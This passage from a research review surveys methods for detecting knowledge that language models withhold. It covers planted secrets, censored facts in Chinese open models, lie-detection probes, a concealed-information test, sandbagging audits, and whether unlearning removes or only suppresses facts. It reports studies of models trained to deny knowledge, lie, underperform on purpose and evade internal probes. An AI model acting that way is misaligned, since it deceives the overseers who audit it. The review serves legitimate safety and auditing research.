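A model that recognises Varnholt's employer but leaves it out of its account of her may have failed to recall the company or may have withheld it. To find out whether any test can distinguish the two, researchers need models they know are withholding something, which are easiest to get by building them.

### Planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained open models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. They planted three kinds of secret:

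- **A word.** The model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never states it.
- **An instruction.** The user's message contains a second instruction in code, for example to reply in the style of a telegram. The model follows it but won't disclose it.
- **The user's gender.** The model answers questions about health or clothing as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

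The training text never stated the word or the gender, so the models had to work them out from hundreds of example conversations.

A denial is evidence of withholding only if the model has the knowledge. The researchers checked this with tasks that required the knowledge. They asked the secret-word models to pick any word and hint at it, gave the instruction model coded instructions it had not seen in training, and asked the gender models 400 two-option questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret. The original models performed at or near chance when they were not told it.

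A smaller model, told what kind of secret to look for, then acted as an auditor and tried to guess it. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. For the instruction, another model scored the best guess from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real one. In the hardest version, the auditor saw a conversation in which someone had demanded the secret. A refusal gave the auditor no clues, so the researchers added information from one technique at a time.

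| Secret | Conversation only | With the best white-box method | With the best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Instruction (similarity score) | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| User's gender (50% by guessing) | 50% | 87% | 98% |

The white-box methods turned the model's internal states into words for the auditor. One showed which words the model would predict if its processing stopped at a middle layer. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state into recurring patterns, each with a written description. The successful black-box methods had the model continue text that the researchers had started, either its own reply or the user's side of the conversation.

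Cywiński and colleagues explain that the white-box methods did worse because a model can refuse to disclose a secret without using it. Its internal states may therefore hold no trace of the secret when it refuses. When the model answered ordinary requests, which required it to use the secret, white-box methods raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85% for the word and from 52% to 85% for the gender. The black-box methods did not need the secret to be active already. They also avoided the start of the model's own turn, where it had learned to refuse.

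Monitoring a model's internal states while it writes an account may miss an omission. Listing Varnholt's degrees and prizes doesn't require her employer's name, so the name may not appear in those states. The tester has to raise the subject of her employer before looking for it.

The word was hard to extract because the training had strongly suppressed one particular English token. The black-box methods worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. In an earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), none of the 20 secret-word models revealed its word when asked directly, but another model guessed 19 of the 20 words from their hints within ten attempts. Facts missing from an account seldom leave such hints.

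Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In a draft of the later study, the researchers trained the word and gender models on little besides the secrets. This biased the secret-word model's internal states so strongly that white-box methods looked far better than they were. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

### Facts that released models suppress

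*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests open-weight models from Chinese developers, without planting any secrets in them. These models often refuse, deflect or give false answers when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have stored at least some of the facts.

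The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. To build a reference list of facts, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, a model without this censorship. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by a second model, which left over 1,500 facts.

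They scored each model in two ways. The first was the share of reference facts in a single answer. The second pooled ten answers to the same question and counted a fact if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The table shows both scores for each model's default behaviour and the best pooled score from any technique they tried.

| Model | One default answer | Ten default answers | Ten answers, best technique | Highest possible completeness of one default answer |
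|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.1% | 26.5% | 73.2% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 68.8% | 85.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 92.0% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 41.3% | 91.7% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 39.5% | 80.5% | 32% |

The last column divides the first score by the third. This gives an upper limit on the share of a model's stored facts that its default answers contain, because the model has probably stored any fact that it states under some technique. DeepSeek-R1's default answers contain at most about a sixth of the facts it has stored from this list. Repeating the question ten times closes only a small part of the gap.

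### Could the training have supplied the facts?

The best technique for Qwen3-VL-8B was further training, which raised its pooled score from 26% to 73%. Models learn facts through training, so the further training may have taught the model what it then stated.

Casademunt and colleagues rule out the training data as the source of the facts. Its examples showed an assistant answering honestly after being told to deceive, or confessing to deception earlier in the conversation, and none concerned the censored topics. Examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than examples written by Western models, so the facts could not have come from a Western model either and must already have been in the weights. The share of reference facts that the model's pooled answers contradicted also fell from 44% to 20%, whereas a model that had only become more willing to guess should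 have made more false statements.

The other four models did best with techniques that didn't change their weights. One technique put truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation, and another had the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. These techniques can't have taught the models the facts, at least not directly.

It is less certain that the models had been withholding all these facts, because each technique could also help a model recall facts it had failed to bring up. For example, the plain-document method produced longer answers, which have room for more facts. Honest content wasn't essential. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary instructions and replies also made its answers more truthful, and earlier answers in the conversation kept much of their benefit when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues, however,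 suggest that some techniques work by weakening a model's ability to hide information. A useful control would be to try the same techniques on subjects that no developer has censored. If the scores rose just as much there, better recall would explain the gain.

The contradictions are stronger evidence of suppression than the gaps are. Failure to recall could explain why an answer doesn't mention restrictions on the Uyghur language, but not why it states that no such restrictions exist. But the model might have learned the false claim from its training text, alongside the true one.

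### When a model judges its own answers

No technique removed every falsehood. After the honesty training, 37% of Qwen3-VL-8B's single answers still contradicted at least one reference fact, down from 45%. The plain-document method cut DeepSeek-R1's rate from 38% to 6%. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the reference facts, scored 4%, so DeepSeek-R1 may have had few falsehoods left to remove.

Some of the models could identify their own false answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. The average of its accuracy on the two groups was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1-mini.

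Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the models were asked directly whether their last reply had contained errors, accuracy fell to 75% for Qwen3-32B and to 34%, worse than chance, for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confessions would have misled a tester who trusted them. Yet the same model could tell truthful answers from untruthful ones when they seemed to come from elsewhere.

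The researchers left out answers that were hard to label, which probably raised these scores. Judging a finished answer also doesn't reveal what it omits, such as a person's employer.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried probes on the same 90 questions. They trained the probes on a large collection of conversations in which an assistant contradicted something stated earlier, then used them to separate false answers about the censored topics from truthful ones. All four kinds of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test again used only answers that a judge model had rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true.

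Their experiment with identical denials is stronger evidence. Two models with different planted goals both denied having one of those goals, so one was lying and the other was honest. Nobody could have told the denials apart from the text, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

Results for other planted goals were weaker, with the probe's AUC ranging from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight models. In a much simpler method, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probability that it would admit lying with the probability that it would deny it. On a typical model this did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

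### The concealed information test

All these detectors look for signs that a statement is false. Forensic psychologists also have a method that looks for signs that someone recognises a fact. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, reviews how it works. An examiner asks a suspect which item a burglar stole and reads out several possibilities. Only one is true, but all are equally plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Sensors record reactions such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance. If the suspect keeps reacting most strongly to the true details, they probably recognise them.

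The method's main advantage is that the examiner can control the risk of a false accusation. A person who knows nothing has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true detail in a list of five, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so on five such questions in a row.

In an experiment by the psychologist David Lykken, published in 1959, the test correctly identified 88% of people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly identified no innocent people. It was less accurate in two studies of Israeli police cases, where it wrongly implicated 2% and 5% of innocent people and missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The police had used only about two questions per suspect, fewer than researchers recommend, and had first given the suspects a different polygraph test, which may have dulled their reactions.

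Ben-Shakhar lists several weaknesses of the test. It fails if innocent people have heard the details from the news or the police. Guilty people can forget minor details, or disguise their reactions by thinking of something exciting when they hear a false detail. Even a clear result shows only that a person has the knowledge, not that they are lying about it, and they may have learned it innocently.

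### Finding the answer a model recognises

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the test to internal states. The model reads a question with its answer options, typically four, and the researcher copies the internal state at the last token of each option. The method then needs some questions that the model is known to answer correctly. From these, it finds what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones inside the model:

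recognition direction = average, over the known questions, of (state at the right answer − average state at the wrong answers)

A linear probe then uses the numbers in this direction as weights to score each option on a new question. The highest-scoring option is the one the model recognises.

Suppose the options for Varnholt's employer are four chemical companies. The tester finds the direction from questions about other people and subjects, then scores the four companies. If the true employer scores highest, the model probably has some link between that company and Varnholt, whatever answer it gives. For Gemma 2 9B, ten such questions were enough to identify the hidden answer 82% of the time, and 160 did no better.

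Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions whose answers they knew. The direction picked out the right answer in 70% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. On questions the models didn't know, it did so in 28% to 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The test also had to rule out probes that only detect the answer the model is about to give. A model told to lie on a two-option question must choose the wrong option, so such a probe can identify the right answer by picking the other one. A probe of this kind scored 0.985, but it fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. The recognition direction passed the same check.

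Another experiment showed that the direction affects the model's behaviour. Adding it to the internal states at a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is small in absolute terms, but it means the model uses at least some of the information the test reads.

A single result is weak evidence of whether the model has stored a fact. Suppose the direction picks the right answer 80% of the time when the model has stored the fact and 30% of the time when it hasn't. If the tester initially gives each case a 50% chance, a hit on Varnholt's employer raises the probability that the model has stored it to only about 73%. Testing six omitted facts gives a much clearer difference, because the tester would expect about five hits if the model had stored them all and about two if it had stored none. For the same reason, Ben-Shakhar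 advises investigators to find as many suitable details as they can.

The choice of decoys matters just as much. If only one of the four companies makes chemicals, a model could pick it only because Varnholt is a chemist, much as an innocent suspect could react to a leaked detail. Replacing Varnholt's name with another chemist's, as with other probes, would show whether this is happening.

### From recognition to withholding

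A multiple-choice question helps to separate withholding from failed recall. The right company is one of the options, so failed recall can't explain why a model that recognises it picks another one. If the model picks the right company, we still don't know why it originally left that company out.

Dingeto's detector uses this idea. It subtracts the recognition score of the option the model chose from the highest recognition score of any option. The difference is zero if the model chose the highest-scoring option and large if another option scored much higher. Dingeto measured how well this difference separated withheld answers from wrong answers caused by ignorance, using three models that researchers had trained to underperform.

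| Model | AUC from internal states | AUC from outputs | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
| Answers correctly only after a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Training interrupts its processing of chosen subjects | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These scores are lower than the recognition figures suggest, especially for the first model. For the other two, signs in the output worked about as well as internal states, because the models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Internal states are most useful when a model conceals confidently. Dingeto compared lies with honest answers to the same questions and found that, as the lies became more confident, the AUC from output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC from internal states stayed near 0.95.

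The comparison also leaves out errors that come from unsettled knowledge, which are common. Dingeto counted an answer as hidden only if the original model could answer the question correctly in every order of the options. The conflicting probe results in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* suggest that less settled knowledge could produce the same pattern without any concealment. A tester who applied the detector to an ordinary model might therefore mistake unsettled knowledge for withholding.

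### Unlearned models

The same test gives a different result for unlearned models. Dingeto looked at models that researchers had trained with two methods to lose knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU scrambles a model's internal states when it reads about a chosen subject, and NPO trains the model against giving the original answers.

| Model and method | Recognition before unlearning | Recognition after |
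|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Unlearning lowered the Gemma and Qwen models' recognition to about their score on questions they had never known, which was 0.35. The Zephyr models kept a little more. By comparison, recognition was 0.93 in the password-locked model and 0.90 in the one with interrupted processing.

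Unlearning could also affect neighbouring subjects. When Dingeto targeted only computer security in one run, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. A developer who deleted facts about Varnholt might likewise weaken facts about her colleagues.

Dingeto describes the test as a way to separate a model that won't answer from one that can't. That fairly describes how a model behaves in use, but a low score doesn't prove that the facts are gone from the weights, because the test reads one kind of internal state and RMU works by disturbing internal states. Dingeto acknowledges that light retraining can bring some of the knowledge back. The test also can't distinguish a fact that unlearning erased from one that the model never stored.

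### What the tester needs, and how a model can evade the test

Dingeto tried to avoid the need for the tester to supply possible answers. The candidates came from the model's own replies to trivia questions, sampled both when it was answering normally and when it was hiding what it knew. For an honest model, the direction identified the right answer 71% of the time, against 42% by chance. For a model trained to hide its answers, the direction was right 74% of the time, but a method using only the candidates' text was right 68% of the time. The approach also fails if the right answer never appears in the samples.

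Police have the same difficulty when they don't know the answer themselves. Japanese investigators sometimes test suspects on a list of places where a weapon might be. In one experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, a version of this test based on brain responses identified the people who knew about a planned attack more reliably than the details they knew. It identified 10 of 12 people, with no false accusations, but only 21 of the 36 details.

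A tester also needs an earlier copy of a released model to detect concealment in it. If the model is already withholding answers, its replies can't show which questions it can answer, so Dingeto finds the direction from a copy made before the training that changed the model. A developer checking its own unlearning will have such a copy, but an outsider examining a commercial model usually won't.

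A model can also learn to evade the test. Dingeto trained one to hide its answers and to make the right option look like the wrong ones internally. When given a trigger, the model still answered 71% of questions correctly. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for questions it didn't know, and more powerful probes did no better. An earlier analysis had suggested that a fixed direction could still detect the hidden answers, but Dingeto retracted that result after finding that the analysis had used the same questions to build and test the direction.

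That model could still be detected by its score. It chose the right answer only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the right answer. Psychologists use the same method to detect feigned memory loss, and Ben-Shakhar calls it the symptom validity test. The test needs only black-box access. A model that knew nothing would get four or fewer right out of 40 four-option questions less than 2% of the time. But few people have 40 facts to ask about, and a model that hid its knowledge by guessing at random would pass.

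*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that feigned weakness can be hard to detect. One team trained some models to underperform by copying a weaker model's answers, and another team had to identify them without knowing how they were made. The second team classified one of five models correctly at first, and two after it could retrain them. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. Similarly, if a little training makes a model state more about Varnholt, the model may have been withholding those facts or may just have become better at recalling them.

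### How far results from planted secrets apply

Some methods that worked on planted secrets failed on real censorship. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked best on all three planted secrets. On both censored Qwen3 models, it did worse than asking normally, with pooled scores of 18% against 26% for one model and 54% against 69% for the other. Sparse autoencoders had helped reveal the user's gender, but Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they helped with the censored facts. Writing the start of the model's reply helped in both settings, though far less with real censorship.

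One likely reason is that a planted secret is usually a single fact, added in one short round of training and needed for the model's task. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise in ordinary development to be spread more widely through a model. Political censorship covers many facts across many topics, and the model can give a false answer without using any of them.

Planting can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) found that many models trained to lie did not verifiably hold the belief they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may be correct. Cooney and Africa built 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning, and found that lie detectors based on internal states or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models told to lie. They conclude that current detectors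 can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that a set-up intended to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

A model's apparent beliefs can depend on who is asking. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and hide this, while behaving normally towards free users. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. A tester who asks about Varnholt in one setting might miss facts that the model withholds only in another.

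Detectors also often fail on unfamiliar kinds of concealment. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), models trained to detect lies barely did better on new kinds of lie than models simply asked to look for them. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether classifiers could tell from a model's short stories if it was hiding knowledge of an unrelated topic, such as athletes or politicians. When the models had been given further training to hide the topic, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, largely because the training had made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive. When the models were only instructed to hide the topic, the classifiers usually failed on unfamiliar models and topics. On models with more than 70 billion weights, they did no better than chance, even with examples from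 the same model.

The Chinese models are a more realistic test, but they may still be a poor guide to how a model treats a private person. The censored events are famous, so the facts probably appeared many times in training, and the researchers chose questions that produced false answers more often than refusals. A model that has learned to be cautious about private individuals is more likely to return a short or empty list. It may also have stored very little about them, and a technique that overcomes its caution could then produce mostly inventions. Researchers could build a closer test by teaching a model facts about invented private people, then training it to be cautious about private people in general without mentioning the invented ones. They would then know both what the model had learned and what the caution had suppressed.

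## After unlearning, are the facts gone or only unspoken?

Suppose the developer tries to delete four of the eight stored facts in the model's account of Varnholt, and the next account states only the other four. That account reads the same whether the four facts have left the weights (removal) or the model still stores them but no longer states them (suppression). If they were removed, the model now stores 12 facts about her, and the account is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, complete. If they were suppressed, the model still stores all 16, and the account is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, complete.

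The developer could be sure the four facts were gone by training a new model without any text that contained them. That costs far too much for a large model, so developers train the existing one a little further. They use a forget set, which lists the facts or texts to delete, and usually a retain set of material the model should keep.

### How unlearning works

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, so that "Graz" becomes less probable after "Edda Varnholt took her doctorate in". The loss has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's other abilities. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding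 the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trace this damage to a penalty that falls on every token in the text, including common words the model needs everywhere. Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

gradient-difference loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but makes forgetting slower.

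Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid, and compares the model with a copy made before unlearning. The push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less probable than it was in the copy. If r is the new probability divided by the old one, the strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent, is

2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ)

The push starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero at a rate that depends on the setting β. With β at 0.1, the push is still at half strength when the answer has become 59,000 times less probable.

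Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's internal states instead of its answers. When the model processes text from the forget set, training pushes the state at one layer towards a random direction, so the later layers receive something close to noise. Training also keeps the state close to its original value for text from the retain set.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

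Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal a strict definition. One of their examples is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Imagine a second model that grew up in a world where the year was 1949. After successful removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds a model came from. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

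I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157). The retraining could not have taught the model these remaining facts, so any that came back must have stayed in the weights after unlearning. The test works only if unlearning suppressed all the facts in much the same way, so that undoing the suppression for some undoes it for others.

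recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% for facts the model had learned in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. These facts were tested with questions about the years of events, exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. The unlearning was mild enough to lower the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, but stronger unlearning did little more to prevent recovery. Even when RMU had cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining still brought back the years of events. Deeb and Roger also recovered the facts from a model that other researchers had hardened against retraining, after a wider search of training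 settings.

Because the test questions were multiple choice, the formula counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 80% and a model that has lost everything scores 25% by guessing among four options, the second model has a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero. Subtracting the 25 points from both scores would lower a recovery rate of 88% to about 83%, so the main result still holds.

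The correction matters more for another of their tests, in which they first taught the model random birth years for invented people. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had not been taught about these people reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short round of later training are stored superficially and are easy to remove. If so, the many studies that teach a model facts about invented people and then remove those facts make unlearning look more effective than it would be on facts from pretraining.

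Failing to recover facts through retraining doesn't prove they were removed. If a model suppressed each fact in a different place, retraining on some of them would not bring back the others. To see how well the retraining test works when facts are selectively suppressed, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years while changing only the first half of its layers. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held every fact. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's stayed at 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted birth years to 83%.

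### Checking the tests on models with known contents

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, uses the same layer-freezing method to check the tests themselves. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a single fact, a birth city chosen from 12. The models were meant to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and no model learned anything about the other 48. Three kinds of reference model show what result each test gives when the answer is already known.

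| Reference model | How Kaleem made it | What it holds about the 48 people to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Training on all 108 people until it knew their cities | Every city |
| Absent | The same training without the 48 people | Nothing |
| Suppressed | The present model after NPO on its upper layers only | Every city, in the lower layers |

For any input, the frozen lower layers of the suppressed models produce exactly the same internal states as those of the present model. A test that doesn't distinguish a suppressed model from an absent one can't show that a real unlearning method has removed anything.

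Forgetting and general damage tend to increase together, so Kaleem compared the models at the first point where each met three conditions: it answered at most 15% of questions about the forgotten people, it kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the others, and its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times its earlier value.

Each test gives every forgotten person a score. The AUC compares the suppressed model's scores with the absent model's, so 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two models. Kaleem trained the absent model three times from different random seeds. On most tests the second and third versions had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first, so differences from 0.5 of that size are noise.

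| Test | AUC, suppressed against absent |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.52–0.55 |
| Reworded questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Prediction if processing stopped at a middle layer | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 |

For the relearning test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the people it had been made to forget and measured how much its accuracy on the other half improved. Kaleem also retrained a control model on people it had never been taught about, to see how much improvement to expect from the retraining alone.

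Someone who only asked the suppressed models questions would have concluded that they had forgotten everything, even though they still stored every city. All three internal tests detected the difference, but a fourth failed. Unlearning passed the fourth test if internal states had moved at least 1.5 times as far for the forgotten people as for people the models had never learned about. In GPT-2 Small, this rule rejected a mathematical procedure that provably erases all the information a linear probe could use. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, it accepted a suppressed model whose lower layers were untouched.

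The reference models also make ordinary mistakes easier to catch. In an earlier version of the study, a bug in how the software lined up inputs made the present GPT-2 model appear to have learned only 38% of the forget-set cities, when it had learned all of them.

### Probes and relearning disagree

Few real unlearning runs reached the matched point. In GPT-2, two of three NPO runs did, and RMU barely affected the facts at all. In Qwen3, RMU only just qualified, and Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 1.35 to include all three NPO runs. Gradient difference failed in both models. These are the AUC values for Qwen3, again measured against the absent model:

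| Test | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prediction if processing stopped at a middle layer | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

After RMU, the probe detected the cities no better than in a model that had never learned them. But retraining the RMU model on the cities of half the people brought back cities for the other half about as readily as it did in the suppressed models. The probe result alone would suggest that RMU had removed the facts, while the relearning test suggests that it only suppressed them.

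Kaleem draws the same conclusion about NPO, on weaker evidence. The AUC values for the probe and for relearning are nearly the same, and a value around 0.6 from 48 people is hard to distinguish from chance. The two methods differ clearly only on a second scale, where the absent model is 0 and the present model is 1. On that scale, the NPO models score between 0.01 and 0.11 with the probe, at a layer three-quarters of the way up, and between 0.70 and 0.84 with relearning. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale becomes unstable when the two reference models barely differ, and that only one absent model went through the relearning test, so nobody knows how much its result would vary. In the two NPO runs in GPT-2, relearning also tends to give higher values (0.61 and 0.69) than probes do (0.52 to 0.61).

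Both models are also tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 596 million weights, and each fact is a single token. Larger models may store and lose facts differently.

The two tests can disagree because a probe reads the internal states that the current weights produce, while relearning shows whether a small change to the weights would bring the answer back. RMU might disrupt the key that a model forms from a name while leaving most of the stored associations intact. A probe would then find no city in the internal state, but a little training on other people could restore the model's ability to form keys for everyone. This explanation is a guess; Kaleem suggests only that the weights may remain close to those that held the facts. The same reasoning applies to Dingeto's recognition test, on which models also scored low after RMU.

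Neither test can prove that a fact is gone, because a probe may target the wrong layer or pattern, and retraining may fail to recover a fact that is still stored. A well-controlled positive result is stronger evidence, because nothing in Kaleem's retraining data revealed the other people's cities. So when the tests disagree, the fact should count as stored. RMU seems to have at least partly suppressed the cities.

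### What makes relearning fast?

Recovering a deleted fact by training the model on that fact is much weaker evidence that it survived unlearning, because any model will eventually learn a fact that way. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a small model from producing a memorised secret. The edited model produced it again after one to three training steps on the secret, but the unedited model also needed two steps to reach the same threshold. Fifty steps of training on related text without the secret did not restore it, although a probe could read it perfectly throughout. Here the probe detected what indirect retraining did not recover, which is the reverse of the RMU result.

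The speed of relearning is easier to interpret when compared with that of models that never had the knowledge. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for a skill rather than a fact. The researchers used gradient ascent to make small chess models unlearn how to keep the king safe, then resumed training without examples of positions in check. Within 12 steps, the models' competence had risen to between 0.81 and 0.91. Models that had never learned the skill improved by less than 0.03.

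Retraining a model on other facts may bring back deleted ones partly because unlearning suppresses the phrasing of the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that standard unlearning weakened the answers' sentence pattern far more than the names in them. When the researchers supplied the pattern, the model filled in the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on other facts phrased the same way would restore the pattern, and the deleted names could return with it. This can't fully explain Kaleem's results, because those test questions already supplied every word up to the city.

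Suppression can sometimes be undone without any training. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned facts by shifting a model's internal states while it ran, without changing its weights. The shift was derived from a different set of facts, so it could not have supplied the answers.

Unlearning can also leave a trace of the deletion itself. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to detect whether an item belonged to the forget set, not to recover its content. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 0.41 bits of this signal remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, out of a possible one bit, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the data. Such a trace might show that someone had asked for Varnholt's deletion. Recovery attacks also tended to succeed more on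 models with a larger trace, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 across two methods. RMU left the smallest trace of the three, but in Kaleem's relearning test, cities unlearned with RMU came back more readily than those unlearned with NPO, so the choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Less probable than for a model that never knew

Every unlearned model that Kaleem examined gave the deleted city a lower probability than a model that had never learned it, which is a sign of suppression. This included models in which probes had not detected the deleted information.

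Kaleem measured this in nats, a logarithmic unit in which each step down divides a probability by about 2.7. The absent GPT-2 model put the correct city at −9 nats on average, or roughly 1 in 8,000. That is low for a choice among 12 cities, presumably because training on other people had taught the model to name a city confidently, usually the wrong one. The two NPO models put the correct city at −33 and −36 nats, making it more than ten billion times less probable than in the absent model. In Qwen3, RMU lowered the correct city's log-probability by about 8 nats. The AUC against the absent model was between 0.10 and 0.17 in every case, so the scores were almost as well separated as in the better internal tests, but in the opposite direction.

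Part of the fall was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities by 10 to 17 nats for people no model had learned about. Another 8 to 32 nats were specific to the forgotten people. The fall may be so large because, under NPO's formula, the push to lower probabilities weakens slowly at Kaleem's setting of β = 0.1.

If the fall is largest for the correct city, the information is still in the weights by Deeb and Roger's definition. Someone could identify Varnholt's birthplace as the city the model avoids most, much as a score below chance can show that a person is faking memory loss. If the fall were equal for all 12 cities, they could tell only that the model had unlearned something about her.

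Kaleem calls this a black-box test, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also needs a matching model that never learned the facts. A developer who could afford to train one at full scale could release that model and wouldn't need unlearning.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, test whether deleted facts are gone by comparing them with invented facts that the model has never seen. They made 820 unlearned versions of models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights and compared the loss on the two kinds of fact, using wordings not used in training. In 498 versions, the loss was significantly lower on the deleted facts, which means the model still partly knew them. The unlearning methods gradient ascent and NPO had mainly suppressed the particular wordings they were trained on.

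They also used true never-taught models to test a common standard for unlearning, which requires a model to match a never-taught one on the original wordings. Versions that met this standard still had a loss 2.82 nats too low on other wordings. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the deleted answers were still too probable, although Kaleem cites this figure as another case of their becoming too improbable. A separate result does support Kaleem, because gradient ascent and NPO made deleted facts much less probable than they are in a never-taught model. The same method can evidently make a fact too improbable in one wording and too probable in another.

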